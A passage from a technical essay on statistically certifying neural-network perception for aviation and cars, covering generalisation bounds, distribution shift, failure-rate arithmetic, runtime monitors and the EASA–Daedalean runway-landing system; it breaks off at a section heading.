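| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 85.2% |
| AutoAugment PyramidNet (best on the original images) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |

The original ImageNet scores came from 50,000 images, for which Hoeffding's tolerance at δ = 0.05 is 0.6 points. ResNet-152's accuracy fell by almost 19 times that amount. The best CIFAR-10 network lost only 2.9 points of accuracy, but its error rate, which a safety case depends on, nearly tripled from 1.6% to 4.5%.

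Chance in drawing the new images explains about one point at most, and the stable ranking of the networks makes overfitting an unlikely cause. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two distributions, and Recht and colleagues showed that a small change in how images are selected can produce one. They built three test sets from the same pool of candidates, varying only how strongly the annotators had to agree.

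| How they chose images for each class | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among those above 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The researchers reviewed the images in all three sets and removed incorrect ones. The results span 14 points, and a team could have reported any of them in good faith.

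Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a flaw in the matching. With about ten annotators per picture, the measured selection frequency is noisy. Most raw Flickr candidates are harder to recognise than ImageNet pictures, which had already passed a filter, so a candidate that scores 7 out of 10 is more likely to have scored too high by chance than an ImageNet picture with the same score. Matching on the noisy score therefore lets in harder pictures. In one version of their simple model, with ten annotators, 29% of the "matched" images follow the unfiltered distribution. When they repeated the measurement with 40 annotators per picture, the average frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had scored slightly higher the first time. After they corrected for the bias, 3.6 ± 1.5 of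 the 11.7 points remained unexplained.

With this correction, the networks account for less of the drop in accuracy, but that should give a certification team little reassurance. Careful researchers tried to draw from the same distribution as before, yet a subtle fault in their selection changed the measured accuracy by about 8 points. A team that filters its runway images for quality could make the same mistake and have no second test set to reveal it.

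The networks in the experiment date from 2018 or earlier, so the size of the drop does not apply to current models. The experiment was also not a severe test, since the new pictures showed the same kinds of objects, photographed by the same kinds of people. Recht and colleagues contrast it with studies that alter existing images by adding noise, a fixed rotation or synthetic snow, all of which also lower accuracy significantly. A new airport or a different camera may change the images far more than collecting a second set from Flickr did.

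### Weighting the sample towards the target

If a team knows how its sample differs from the conditions of use, it can correct the average. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each image x by

w(x) = (probability of x under T) / (probability of x under S)

Averaged over S, the weighted loss equals R_T(f), because the source probability cancels.

Suppose 90% of the test images are from daylight and 10% from dusk, while real landings are 60% daylight and 40% dusk. The weights are then 0.67 for daylight images and 4 for dusk images. If the network errs on 1% of daylight images and 6% of dusk images, its plain sample error is 1.5%, but its weighted error is 3.0%. Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. The usual estimate of the effective sample size is n divided by the average squared weight, which is 2 here, so 10,000 images count as 5,000.

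The method assumes covariate shift and requires every kind of image in the target to occur in the source. If the source sample has no dusk images, weighting cannot make up for them. The weights must also be known. The team can get them from flight records for a few recorded conditions, but for whole images it would have to estimate the ratio of two probabilities for pictures that never occur twice. If a classifier can separate summer from winter images perfectly, the two distributions do not overlap, and the ratio is zero on every source image. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a two-dimensional example in which source and target occupy different quadrants, and adaptation is impossible without a further assumption.

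Weighting the training images can even make a network worse. In another pair of examples from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, source pictures are spread evenly over brightness from 0 to 1. With suitable numbers, those between 0.7 and 0.9 show no runway and the rest do. The target contains only pictures brighter than 0.9, and the classifier labels a picture "runway" if its brightness is below some threshold. Training on the plain sample sets the threshold at 0.7, so the classifier labels every target picture "no runway". The weighted sample uses only the brightest source pictures, and training on it makes the classifier label every target picture "runway". If pictures of the same brightness have the same label in the target as in the source, weighting reduces the error from 100% to 0%. If the target pictures show no runways, weighting raises it from 0% to 100%. The second case violates covariate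 shift, but the team cannot detect the violation from the labelled source images and unlabelled target images, because they are the same in both cases.

### Guarding against every nearby distribution

Distributionally robust bounds hold for every distribution within a stated distance of the source, so they do not require knowing the target. Their guarantee depends on that distance.

If the total variation distance between the distributions of images in testing and in use is τ, the probability of any event differs by at most τ between them, so the error can rise by at most τ. If the test set limits the error to 0.1% and τ is 1%, the limit in use is 1.1%. Ben-David and colleagues state a bound of this type, with a further term for changed labels, but set it aside because samples cannot give an accurate estimate of the distance. The distance between summer and winter photographs may be close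 to 1, which would make the bound useless.

A second option is to assume a limit on how much more common any scene can become. If no scene is more than M times as frequent in use as in the source, the error can grow by at most a factor of M. For M = 10, an error limit of 0.17% becomes 1.7%. The assumption fails if a scene that occurs in use had zero probability in the source, since no finite M covers it.

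Other robust bounds use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one must change the pixels to turn one distribution into the other. They suit small changes such as sensor noise. They are less suited to snow, which changes much of the picture by a large amount, because a bound that allows for all pixel changes of that total size also allows for changes that turn a runway into a meadow.

The most usable version of the guarantee bounds the error separately in each named condition, such as daylight, dusk or rain. The largest of these bounds then holds for every possible mix of the conditions. To show with 95% confidence overall that the error is below 1% in each of 20 conditions, a team needs about 600 independent images per condition, or 12,000 in total, and the system must make no mistakes on them. Bounding the average error over one known mix would take 299 such images. The extra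 images protect against a change in the mix, but not against changes within a condition, such as a different kind of rain.

### Scenes the sample never contained

A scene that makes up one image in 10,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 independent images. If the scene lasts for a whole approach, the relevant sample size is the number of approaches, and 200 independent approaches have the same 37% chance of missing a condition that affects one approach in 200. The network may fail on every such scene without violating the error bound, which matters if the scene is common at the airport where the aircraft is used.

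The Good-Turing estimate uses a sample to estimate the probability that the next observation will be of a type not yet seen. This probability is roughly the share of observations whose type has occurred exactly once. If 12 of the 200 approaches each show a condition that no other approach shows, the estimate is that about 6% of future approaches will show a condition absent from the sample. The estimate depends on how finely the team divides conditions into types, and it does not identify the missing types.

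### Wrong labels

Every bound discussed here limits how often the network disagrees with the labels, which may themselves be wrong. By the triangle inequality used above, the true error is at most the disagreement rate plus the rate of wrong labels. Suppose a network agrees with all 10,000 labels, so the disagreement rate is below 0.03% at 95% confidence. If up to 0.5% of the labels could be wrong, the team can claim only that the true error is below 0.53%, and more images labelled in the same way will not bring this bound below 0.5%.

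Teams often recheck the images on which the network and the label disagree. This catches cases where the network was right and the annotator wrong, but misses those where both made the same mistake. Such shared mistakes are likely if the same annotators labelled the training set. To bound how common they are, teams have to check a random sample of all the labels, including those that the network matched. If 3,000 randomly chosen labels all prove correct, the label error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence.

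Some images have no correct label to check against. Recht and colleagues note that many ImageNet classes lack an exact definition. Even for a class that seems clearer, such as "runway", annotators need a rule for a closed runway, a taxiway of the same width, or a runway with only its far end visible through fog.

### Small deliberate changes

An attacker who alters an image does not draw it from P, so an average over P does not limit the attacker's success. For example, a linear classifier on 10,000 pixels might have weights that are each +0.01 or −0.01, which gives a weight vector of length 1. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by 1% of the brightness range, the changes mostly cancel and the score typically moves by 0.01. If an attacker instead matches the direction of each change to the sign of the weight, changes of the same size add up and the score moves by 1. The classifier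 could have a true error near zero even though almost every image has a misclassified neighbour that looks identical to it.

Robustness to attacks is also a poor proxy for robustness to ordinary shifts. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist small pixel changes, and its accuracy on the new images fell as much as that of other networks with the same original score.

A team can apply the theory to attacks by setting the loss to 1 when some allowed change to the image would alter the network's answer, and to 0 otherwise. The average of this loss over P is an ordinary expected value, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it. Blohm's robustness certificates have this form, but they cover only altered versions of images from P.

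### Can a list of conditions stand in for a distribution?

Engineers usually describe the world of use with an operational design domain, which lists the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as visibility above 5 km, daylight or dusk, and paved runways of a certain width. It does not specify how often each condition occurs, so infinitely many probability distributions are consistent with it. If a network has an error of 1% in daylight and 6% at dusk, its average error could be anywhere between those two figures, depending on how much of its use is at dusk.

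In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and Daedalean, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) treat input that fits the distribution identified from the requirements during development as an essential prerequisite for performance guarantees. They also ask for data that is both complete and representative. A complete data set has examples of every listed condition, and a representative one has them in the proportions met in use.

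Completeness is easier to check, but on its own it does not justify any claim about the error rate. Take eight parameters, such as distance, sun angle and cloud cover, with five levels each. They form 390,625 combinations, so testing 600 images of each would take 234 million images. Testers often settle for covering every pair of levels, and a few dozen well-chosen images can cover all 700 pairs. If a network passes on all those images, no pair of levels always makes it fail. But because testers choose the images deliberately rather than at random, the result does not support even the weak limit on the error rate that a few dozen random images would give.

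Matching the frequency of each parameter separately is not enough either. Suppose 10% of landings are in snow and 10% are at night, and the network fails on every snowy night landing but no others. Its error is 0% if none of the snowy landings are at night, and 10% if all of them are. The joint frequencies therefore matter, as do features missing from the list. A data set could have the right share of every listed condition and still show only runways with fresh paint.

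Deliberate coverage is still better for finding failures, because most images in a representative sample show clear afternoons. A team can keep that coverage and also bound the overall error in use if it draws images at random within each condition, which a coverage checklist does not require. It then bounds the error in each condition and weights the bounds by how often the conditions occur in flight records.

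Operators then need to track how often each condition occurs in service. A monitor that examines one image at a time can reject an image from outside the listed conditions, but it cannot detect that dusk landings have risen from 10% to 40% of the total, because each dusk image is permitted. An operator who logs conditions would see the change within a few dozen flights. If the error within each condition has stayed the same, the operator can calculate the new average error from the old measurements and the new frequencies, without labelling more images.

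## From error per image to the rate of dangerous failures

A generalisation bound limits the share of images that a network gets wrong, but safety requirements usually limit how many dangerous failures happen per hour. The best-known requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure in 10^9 flight hours. To convert error per image into dangerous failures per hour, a team needs the camera's frame rate, the way mistakes cluster in time and the share of mistakes that put anyone in danger, none of which the bound provides.

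### Converting frames to hours

If a detector makes no mistakes on 10,000 independent images, the zero-failure rule bounds its error rate at 0.03% with 95% confidence. A camera at 10 frames per second takes 36,000 frames an hour, so the expected number of wrong frames is at most 10.8 an hour. This multiplication is valid however much the frames resemble one another, because expected values add whether or not the frames are independent.

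How often a detector fails depends on how its wrong frames cluster as well as how many there are. At 10 frames per second, an error rate of 0.03% gives an average of 10.8 wrong frames per hour. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a given hour is 99.998%. But if low sun blinds the detector for five seconds at a time, the errors come in runs of 50 frames. The same average then amounts to one run every 4.6 hours, and the chance of a run starting in a given hour is about 19%.

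Here the assumption of independence is too pessimistic, but it becomes far too optimistic once the system filters its detections. Suppose the system acts on a detection only after ten frames in a row agree. If mistakes were independent, ten particular frames in a row would all be wrong with probability 0.0003^10, or about 6 × 10^−36. But when mistakes come in runs of 50 frames, every run gets past the filter.

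A more careful conversion is

dangerous failures per hour = 3,600 · r · p · d / m

where r is the number of frames per second, p the error rate per frame, m the average length of a run of mistakes in frames, and d the fraction of runs that lead to danger. With r = 10, p = 0.0003, m = 50 and d = 1/1,000, the result is about 2 × 10^−4 per hour, some 200,000 times the catastrophic limit. The test set bounds only p. To measure m and d, the team has to observe mistakes in continuous operation, and a detector that made no mistakes in testing provides none to observe.

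### One failure in a billion hours

The team could avoid the conversion by testing the whole system in flight and counting failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is exp(−λT). For λ = 10^−9 per hour, this probability falls to 5% when T is about 3 × 10^9 hours, or 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would take 340 years, and a single failure during the test would raise the required flight time to 4.7 × 10^9 hours.

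The same difficulty arises with ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a program that must have a failure probability below 10^−9 over a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^−9 per hour. At 10 inputs per second, the program may fail on at most 2.78 × 10^−15 of its inputs. A program that just met this standard would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait to 114 years.

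Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. A program that receives one input a day and processes it in a tenth of a second could go through the required number of inputs in 1.32 years. A neural network doesn't benefit in the same way, even though a computer can score stored images much faster than a camera takes them, because the test needs new independent scenes, which can be collected only as fast as aircraft encounter them in flight.

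Fixing failures as they appear can take far too long to reach the target failure rate. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the improvement in an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% to 0.08% of inputs as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take over 300,000 years. Such extrapolation is even more doubtful for a neural network, because retraining on one failure can change the network's output on any other image.

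Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown failure rate as something one can hold beliefs about. Suppose an observer starts with no preference among possible rates and then sees t₀ hours without failure. The observer's belief about λ now has density t₀·exp(−λt₀), and averaging the survival probability exp(−λt) over it gives

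P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another ten without one is 99%, but the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%. An observer who wants an even chance of a further 10^9 failure-free hours must already have seen 10^9. Strong beliefs held before the test can shorten it, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. In one example, an observer who wants to conclude after only 1,000 hours of testing that the median time to the next failure is a million hours must start out believing that it is about a million.

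A good record with earlier products justifies only modest confidence that the next one will meet its target. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 successes, the next product still has about a one in 22 chance of missing its target.

Such strict requirements are not absurd. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at a failure rate of 10^−9 per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years, and that each aircraft has many critical systems. They add that the aviation figure, as they quote it, excluded software faults.

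### The same sum for cars

Road traffic offers an easier target because human drivers have fatal accidents much more often than airliners fail catastrophically. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving continuously at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths.

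At 25 miles per hour, the human rate is about 2.7 × 10^−7 deaths per hour, which is 270 times the aviation limit. Injuries are more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so fewer than four million injury-free miles would be enough for that comparison. Kalra and Paddock asked what developers can show before release. After release, a fleet of 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in about six weeks, but the public would share the risk during that time, and the count would start again if an update changed how the cars drive.

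*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the estimates from RAND (Kalra and Paddock), Mobileye and Volvo for relying on a Gaussian approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few. The figure of 275 million miles comes from an exact formula, so the objection does not affect it. The objection applies to RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for showing a 20% improvement on human drivers, but an exact Poisson calculation raises that only to a little over 6 billion.

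Kalra and Paddock's conclusion also depends on using only the driving record as evidence. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), a post on a system-safety mailing list, quotes a message in which Strigini agrees with the conclusion if accident-free driving is the only evidence. The main replies to the argument therefore try to add other evidence.

### Putting error bounds into a hazard analysis

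Safety engineers routinely combine the failure probabilities of hardware parts into the probability of a hazard and compare it with a tolerable hazard rate. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose treating a learned classifier as another part, using a generalisation bound as its error probability. If the bound is too high, developers add training data and try again.

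Kaindl and Kramer present this as a vision and give no numerical example. Bounds calculated from training data are discouraging. At 10 frames per second, the 12.4% bound that Göring and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 would allow about 4,500 wrong frames an hour. Kaindl and Kramer admit that adding hand-picked difficult cases may break the assumption that training and test data share a distribution, and that their procedure uses statistics heuristically. Repeating the procedure until the bound is low enough also uses up part of δ at each attempt.

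A hazard analysis can also go wrong by multiplying an average error bound by the frequency of dangerous conditions. Suppose a missed pedestrian is dangerous only at night on an unlit road, which accounts for 1% of images, and the detector's average error is at most 0.03%. Multiplying the two gives a dangerous error rate of 3 × 10^−6 per image. But all the errors could occur on those dark roads without violating the average bound, which would make the dangerous error rate 0.03%, a hundred times higher. The team needs a separate error bound for dark roads.

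### Starting from partial knowledge

A Bayesian calculation can include evidence from outside the test, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Few engineers could defend such a prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 10^−5", and the method finds the least favourable prior that agrees with them.

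*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to neural networks. It equates the true error under the 0-1 loss with the probability of failure on demand, a standard reliability measure for systems that act only when called on. A demand could be a single image or a whole landing approach.

Suppose the assessor is θ sure that the failure probability per approach is at most p₀, and the requirement is a higher figure, p₁. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at p₀, where a good system is most likely to fail the test, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p₁, where a bad system is most likely to pass. After n approaches without failure, Bayes' rule gives

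confidence that the requirement holds ≥ θ(1 − p₀)^n / ( θ(1 − p₀)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p₁)^n )

With θ = 90%, p₀ = 10^−5 and p₁ = 10^−4, about 8,300 failure-free approaches raise the confidence to 95%. The zero-failure rule needs 30,000, although its 95% describes the test procedure, not a degree of belief. If p₀ and p₁ are equal, the confidence stays at θ however long the test runs, because testing cannot distinguish a system exactly at the limit from one just above it.

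This saving is useful for a requirement of 10^−4, but it does not make 10^−9 per hour testable. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the rate is below 10^−10 per hour still needs 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% sure that it is below 10^−9.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the initial belief on how developers built and checked the network, including generalisation bounds and formal verification of robustness. No such bound for an image network comes near 10^−5. For conventional software, some assessors instead argue that careful development gives a real chance that the program has no faults. Zhao and colleagues apply a version of this argument to networks, hoping to eliminate every error except those due to ambiguous images. Three years later, Zhao co-wrote *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and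 colleagues, 2023). They doubt that a perfect or possibly perfect network exists for any real application, because failures are too easy to find. The later view fits the evidence better, and it rules out the strongest kind of initial belief.

The published theorems for conservative Bayesian inference assume that demands are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, so video data and changing conditions are problems for this method too. Zhao and colleagues list both as open challenges.

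### Two systems that fail together

Redundancy appears to let a team reach very low failure rates with components it can test. If two detectors each miss the runway on one approach in 10,000 and fail independently, both miss it on one approach in 100 million.

But some approaches are harder than others. Let q(x) be the probability that a detector fails on an approach with conditions x, and suppose two separately developed detectors have the same q. Even if their failures are independent once the conditions are given,

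P(both fail) = average of q(x)² = (average of q(x))² + variance of q(x)

Suppose haze affects 1% of approaches, and each detector misses the runway on 1% of hazy approaches and never otherwise. Each has an overall miss rate of 10^−4, as before. Both fail on 1% × 1% × 1% of approaches, or one in a million, which is 100 times the rate for independent failures. Littlewood and Strigini give this variation in difficulty as one reason separately written programs fail together. Another is that different programmers make similar mistakes.

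Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together so much more often than independence predicts that the experimenters rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini nevertheless report clear evidence, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that diversity can be expected to improve reliability over a single version. Two networks trained on the same images have less diversity than two programs written by separate teams, since the networks share the gaps in the data and the errors in the labels.

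For two different kinds of system, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be close to zero. Fog can blind a camera and radio jamming can disrupt a satellite receiver, but neither affects both. This is a good reason to combine them, but testing cannot confirm, at the level required, that the covariance is so small. Butler and Finelli imagine program versions that each fail with probability 10^−5 per hour and fail together at a rate of 10^−7 per hour. A tester could watch them for 100 years and probably see no joint failure. If the tester then assumed independence, they would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10^−10 per hour, when the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

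### Monitors that reject doubtful images

A runtime monitor checks the network during operation and rejects any output that appears untrustworthy, so that the system can hand control to the pilot or abort the landing. Safety then depends on the probability that the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output. Bensalem and colleagues observe that a monitor that rejects everything reduces this probability to zero but makes the system useless.

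To estimate how often the monitor misses errors, a team has to test it on images the network gets wrong. Suppose the network is wrong on 0.1% of images. To show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of these errors, the team needs about 300 errors with no misses, which means scoring about 300,000 independent images. Multiplying the two rates gives a rate of undetected errors of 10^−5 per image. If the team instead tests the network and monitor as one system on those 300,000 images, and no error goes undetected, the zero-failure rule also gives 10^−5. The monitor makes the system safer, but it does not reduce the amount of test data needed to show a given rate.

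A monitor can contribute more if it checks the assumption behind a proof. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) studied an Audi network that turns a camera image into the next point for the car to steer towards. They wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. Nobody can express "the road bends right" as a condition on pixels, so they trained a small second network to recognise it from values in the first network's late layers. They recorded the range of each value on the training images, then proved the property for every combination of values that lies within these ranges and that the second network labels "bends right". In operation, a monitor raises a warning if any value leaves its range.

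The monitor detects every violation of the ranges, because it only compares numbers. But the second network may fail to recognise a right bend, and the proof then does not cover that image. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend that the second network misses, the claim holds with probability only 1 − γ. When bends are rare, the share of bends left out is much larger than γ. If 5% of images show right bends and γ is 0.1%, the proof leaves out 2% of the bends. The team can bound γ only by testing on labelled images, which requires the usual sample sizes. Cheng and colleagues also failed to prove the more useful property that the network never suggests driving straight on in a right bend.

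Bensalem and colleagues propose a monitor for networks without a formal specification. It groups past decisions by their internal features, draws a box around each group, and accepts a new answer only if its features fall in a box of correct past decisions. They want one bound on the error rate inside each box and another on how reliably the monitor determines whether an image belongs in a box, but leave combining the two to future work. They suggest calculating each box's error bound from the known examples inside it. If those examples were also used to draw and label the box, a valid bound needs fresh images. With 100 boxes, 3,000 fresh images in each and no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.25% in every box at once.

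Geometry provides a check that does not depend on learning. The landing system by Valentin and colleagues (2025) adapts a consistency test from satellite navigation. An aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, while the four corners of a runway give eight image coordinates. If the network misplaces one corner, usually no position and orientation fit all eight coordinates, and the system can reject the image. The check misses errors that are consistent with one another, such as when the network accurately marks the four corners of a parallel taxiway of the same shape instead of the runway.

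### When an error changes the next image

A mistake on one test image has no effect on the next, but in flight a wrong position estimate can steer the aircraft off course, and the camera then captures the runway from an angle that may be absent from the test data.

Suppose an approach lasts 1,000 frames and the network errs on one frame in 100,000 as long as the aircraft stays on its normal path. On recorded flights, the expected number of wrong frames per approach is 0.01. Now suppose the first error pushes the aircraft so far off its path that the network gets every later frame wrong. An error still occurs on about 1% of approaches, but on average 500 wrong frames follow it. The expected number of wrong frames per approach rises to about 5, and the error rate in use is 500 times the rate on the test set. Feedback can also help, for example when a brief error moves the aircraft by a few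 centimetres and the next correct frame brings it back. Recorded video cannot show whether feedback will correct an error or make it worse.

The statistical remedy, as for clustered video frames, is to count whole approaches instead of images. The loss is 1 if an approach ends in a dangerous failure and 0 otherwise. The effects of error clustering, the filter, the monitor and the feedback all occur within an approach, so none of them needs a separate assumption.

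Majumdar and others applied the PAC-Bayes bound to robot controllers in this way. Each training example is an environment, such as a room with obstacles, and the loss is measured over the robot's whole run through it. The bound limits the average loss in new environments from the same distribution, for a controller drawn at random from the posterior. They tested the method in simulation on obstacle avoidance and grasping, and on a small drone flying among obstacles.

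The drawback is that n is small. With 1,000 training environments, no failures, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 50 between prior and posterior, the PAC-Bayes formula bounds the failure rate at 5.6% per environment. Testing a finished controller on 1,000 fresh environments without a failure gives a bound of 0.3%.

Simulators can produce millions of runs, and 30 million simulated approaches without a failure would put an upper limit of 10^−7 per approach on the failure rate. That limit applies to the simulator's own distribution. If real approaches differ from simulated ones by a total variation distance of 0.1%, the upper limit on the real failure rate is about 0.1%, and more simulations cannot bring it below that.

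### Which rates testing can support

The table applies the zero-failure rule to flight hours. It assumes an unchanged system, a constant failure rate and an aircraft that flies about 3,300 hours a year, in line with Littlewood and Strigini's fleet example.

| Flight hours without a dangerous failure | Roughly equivalent to | Upper limit per hour at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | a test campaign | 3 × 10^−3 |
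| 100,000 | 30 aircraft for a year | 3 × 10^−5 |
| 10 million | 1,000 aircraft for 3 years | 3 × 10^−7 |
| 100 million | 1,000 aircraft for 30 years | 3 × 10^−8 |
| 3 billion | 1,000 aircraft for 900 years | 10^−9 |

Before a system enters service, statistical bounds alone can realistically support claims of failure rates down to about 10^−4 or 10^−5 per hour. Later data from a large fleet can extend this to about 10^−7 per hour. Even if 1,000 aircraft flew their whole lives without a failure, the upper limit on the rate would still be 30 times 10^−9 per hour. A landing system runs only for the last few minutes of a flight, so a limit per approach suits it better. 30,000 independent approaches without failure support a limit of 10^−4 per approach.

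Industrial standards reflect the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest level, but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The UK nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite never allow a claim of fewer than 10^−4 failures per demand for safety-critical software, so plants also need separate safety mechanisms. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, make it a design rule that a system's reliability should not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

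A landing system designed by this rule might claim 10^−4 undetected failures per approach for its camera network, supported by 30,000 approaches. To reach 10^−9, a second safeguard would have to fail on at most one in 100,000 of the approaches where the network has failed. The safeguard's average failure rate over all approaches is not enough to show this, for the reason the hazy approaches showed. Demonstrating it statistically would take about 300,000 observed network failures, which at a rate of 10^−4 would require three billion approaches. The remaining factor of 100,000 therefore rests on an engineering argument for why the camera and the safeguard do not fail for the same reason.

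## How aviation has used the theory

Daedalean's landing system became aviation's main test case for this theory. From July 2019 to March 2020, the company and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked on how a manufacturer could justify putting a neural network in an aircraft. Their second project ran until May 2021. Daedalean's project with the FAA, from September 2020 to September 2021, applied the method from the EASA work to a prototype that flew.

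All three projects faced the difficulty that DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, expects engineers to trace code back to requirements, which nobody can do for millions of trained weights. One response is to develop tools that explain a network's decisions. In Future Transport News' *Explainable AI* (2022), Daedalean argued against relying on these tools. It proposed that manufacturers instead demonstrate generalisation and measure the "domain gaps" between their training data and the conditions of use.

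### A process built around a bound

The first joint project produced a 2020 report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*. EASA described it as a first major step towards "learning assurance", which is the equivalent for trained models of the development assurance that aviation requires elsewhere. The report is best known for its W-shaped process. Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. The W adds steps for data and training in the middle.

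Balduzzi and colleagues explain that the process should ensure that the finished product satisfies a generalisation bound. They state the bound in the general form introduced earlier, with a tolerance ε and a confidence parameter δ. Each step protects something the bound depends on, as the table shows.

| Step | What the team does | What this protects |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | Defines the operating conditions and collects separate training, validation and test sets | The samples come from the distribution met in use |
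| Learning process management | Chooses metrics, targets and candidate architectures before training | The team does not adjust its goals to fit the results |
| Model training | Trains networks and compares them on the validation set | The test set stays unseen |
| Learning process verification | Scores the chosen network on the test set and studies its errors | The error estimate is fair |
| Model implementation | Converts the network to run on the aircraft's hardware | The converted network behaves like the original |
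| Inference model verification and integration | Checks the converted network, alone and within the whole system | The bound covers the network that flies |
| Independent data and learning verification | Reviews how the team collected and used its data | The earlier steps did what they were meant to do |

During the conversion step, engineers may store each weight with fewer bits or remove some weights, and a bound for the original network does not automatically cover the converted one. Cima and colleagues, who wrote up the second EASA project, treat preserving guarantees during conversion as a fundamental requirement. The most direct check is to score the converted network on the test images.

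Balduzzi and colleagues would ideally have a separate team build the test set from the written requirements. This keeps the images away from the developers and shows whether the requirements define the operating conditions clearly enough for someone else to follow. Cima and colleagues also correct a passage in the 2020 report that could mislead readers into thinking developers may use the test set while still improving the network. They allow a team to score several models on the test set, but only under careful control.

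The process sets out the conditions for a guarantee but does not give a value for ε. The team must then choose a theorem that gives one.

### Which bounds the reports favour

Chapter 5 of the 2020 report surveyed the available bounds. Balduzzi and colleagues divide them into bounds based on training or model complexity and bounds based on validation or test data. They warn that complexity-based bounds for deep networks are either vacuous or much weaker than observed performance.

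They therefore recommend evaluating on a large data set to measure performance, and using complexity-based bounds to look for overfitting or needlessly complex architectures. They compare this to conventional software assurance, where engineers both run a program and examine its code. In the FAA project, they had time only for the evaluation.

This is a reasonable choice for the performance figure. The comparison with examining code is less convincing, because code review can find a specific fault, while the complexity measures discussed earlier often fail even to rank networks correctly.

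Balduzzi and colleagues also write that performance on unseen data can come as close as desired to performance in development, "given enough training data". Their own network consists of four smaller networks with about 2.25 million weights each. If the VC dimension of one of these were equal to its number of weights, it would take about nine billion independent images for the VC bound to limit the gap between the two performances to 0.05. At the camera's 6 frames per second, that is more than 400,000 hours of video with a runway in view.

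### The landing system and its data

The system is for small aircraft landing on hard runways in daylight, with visibility of at least 4 km. It gives guidance from 2 nautical miles to 0.3 nautical miles from the runway. One network finds runways in the 12.3-megapixel camera image, and conventional software tracks them. The software then cuts out the selected runway and shrinks the cut-out to 128 by 128 pixels for a second network, the runway extractor.

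The extractor estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the coordinates of the point where its two long edges would meet. Conventional geometry turns these into the aircraft's position and orientation. A small runway nearby and a large one further away can look the same in a single camera's image, so the system looks up the runway's width in a database. A Kalman filter then smooths the result by combining each new estimate with a prediction based on earlier ones.

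The extractor also estimates its own uncertainty. Each of its four networks predicts how large its errors are likely to be, and disagreement between the four increases the overall estimate. A monitor rejects images with too much uncertainty, since they may be unlike anything in the training data. Daedalean had not finished the monitor before the test flights, so it was switched off.

The team had more than 200,000 labelled real images from 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and over 30,000 synthetic ones. About 85% went into the training set. The team randomly altered these training images to produce some 100 million examples, about 500 versions of each original. The alterations may improve the network, but they do not increase the number of independent examples used to calculate a generalisation bound.

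The team validated the network on several sets of about 2,000 images each. One was a random selection of real frames, and Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that some were taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Other sets were more demanding because they contained whole approaches that the team had kept out of training, or runways that did not appear in the training data. These sets follow the sound practice of splitting data by flight and by site.

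The team did not use a test set because the system was still at the design stage and because of the time and money a suitable set would have required. They used validation images in the analysis instead.

### Eighteen approaches in Florida

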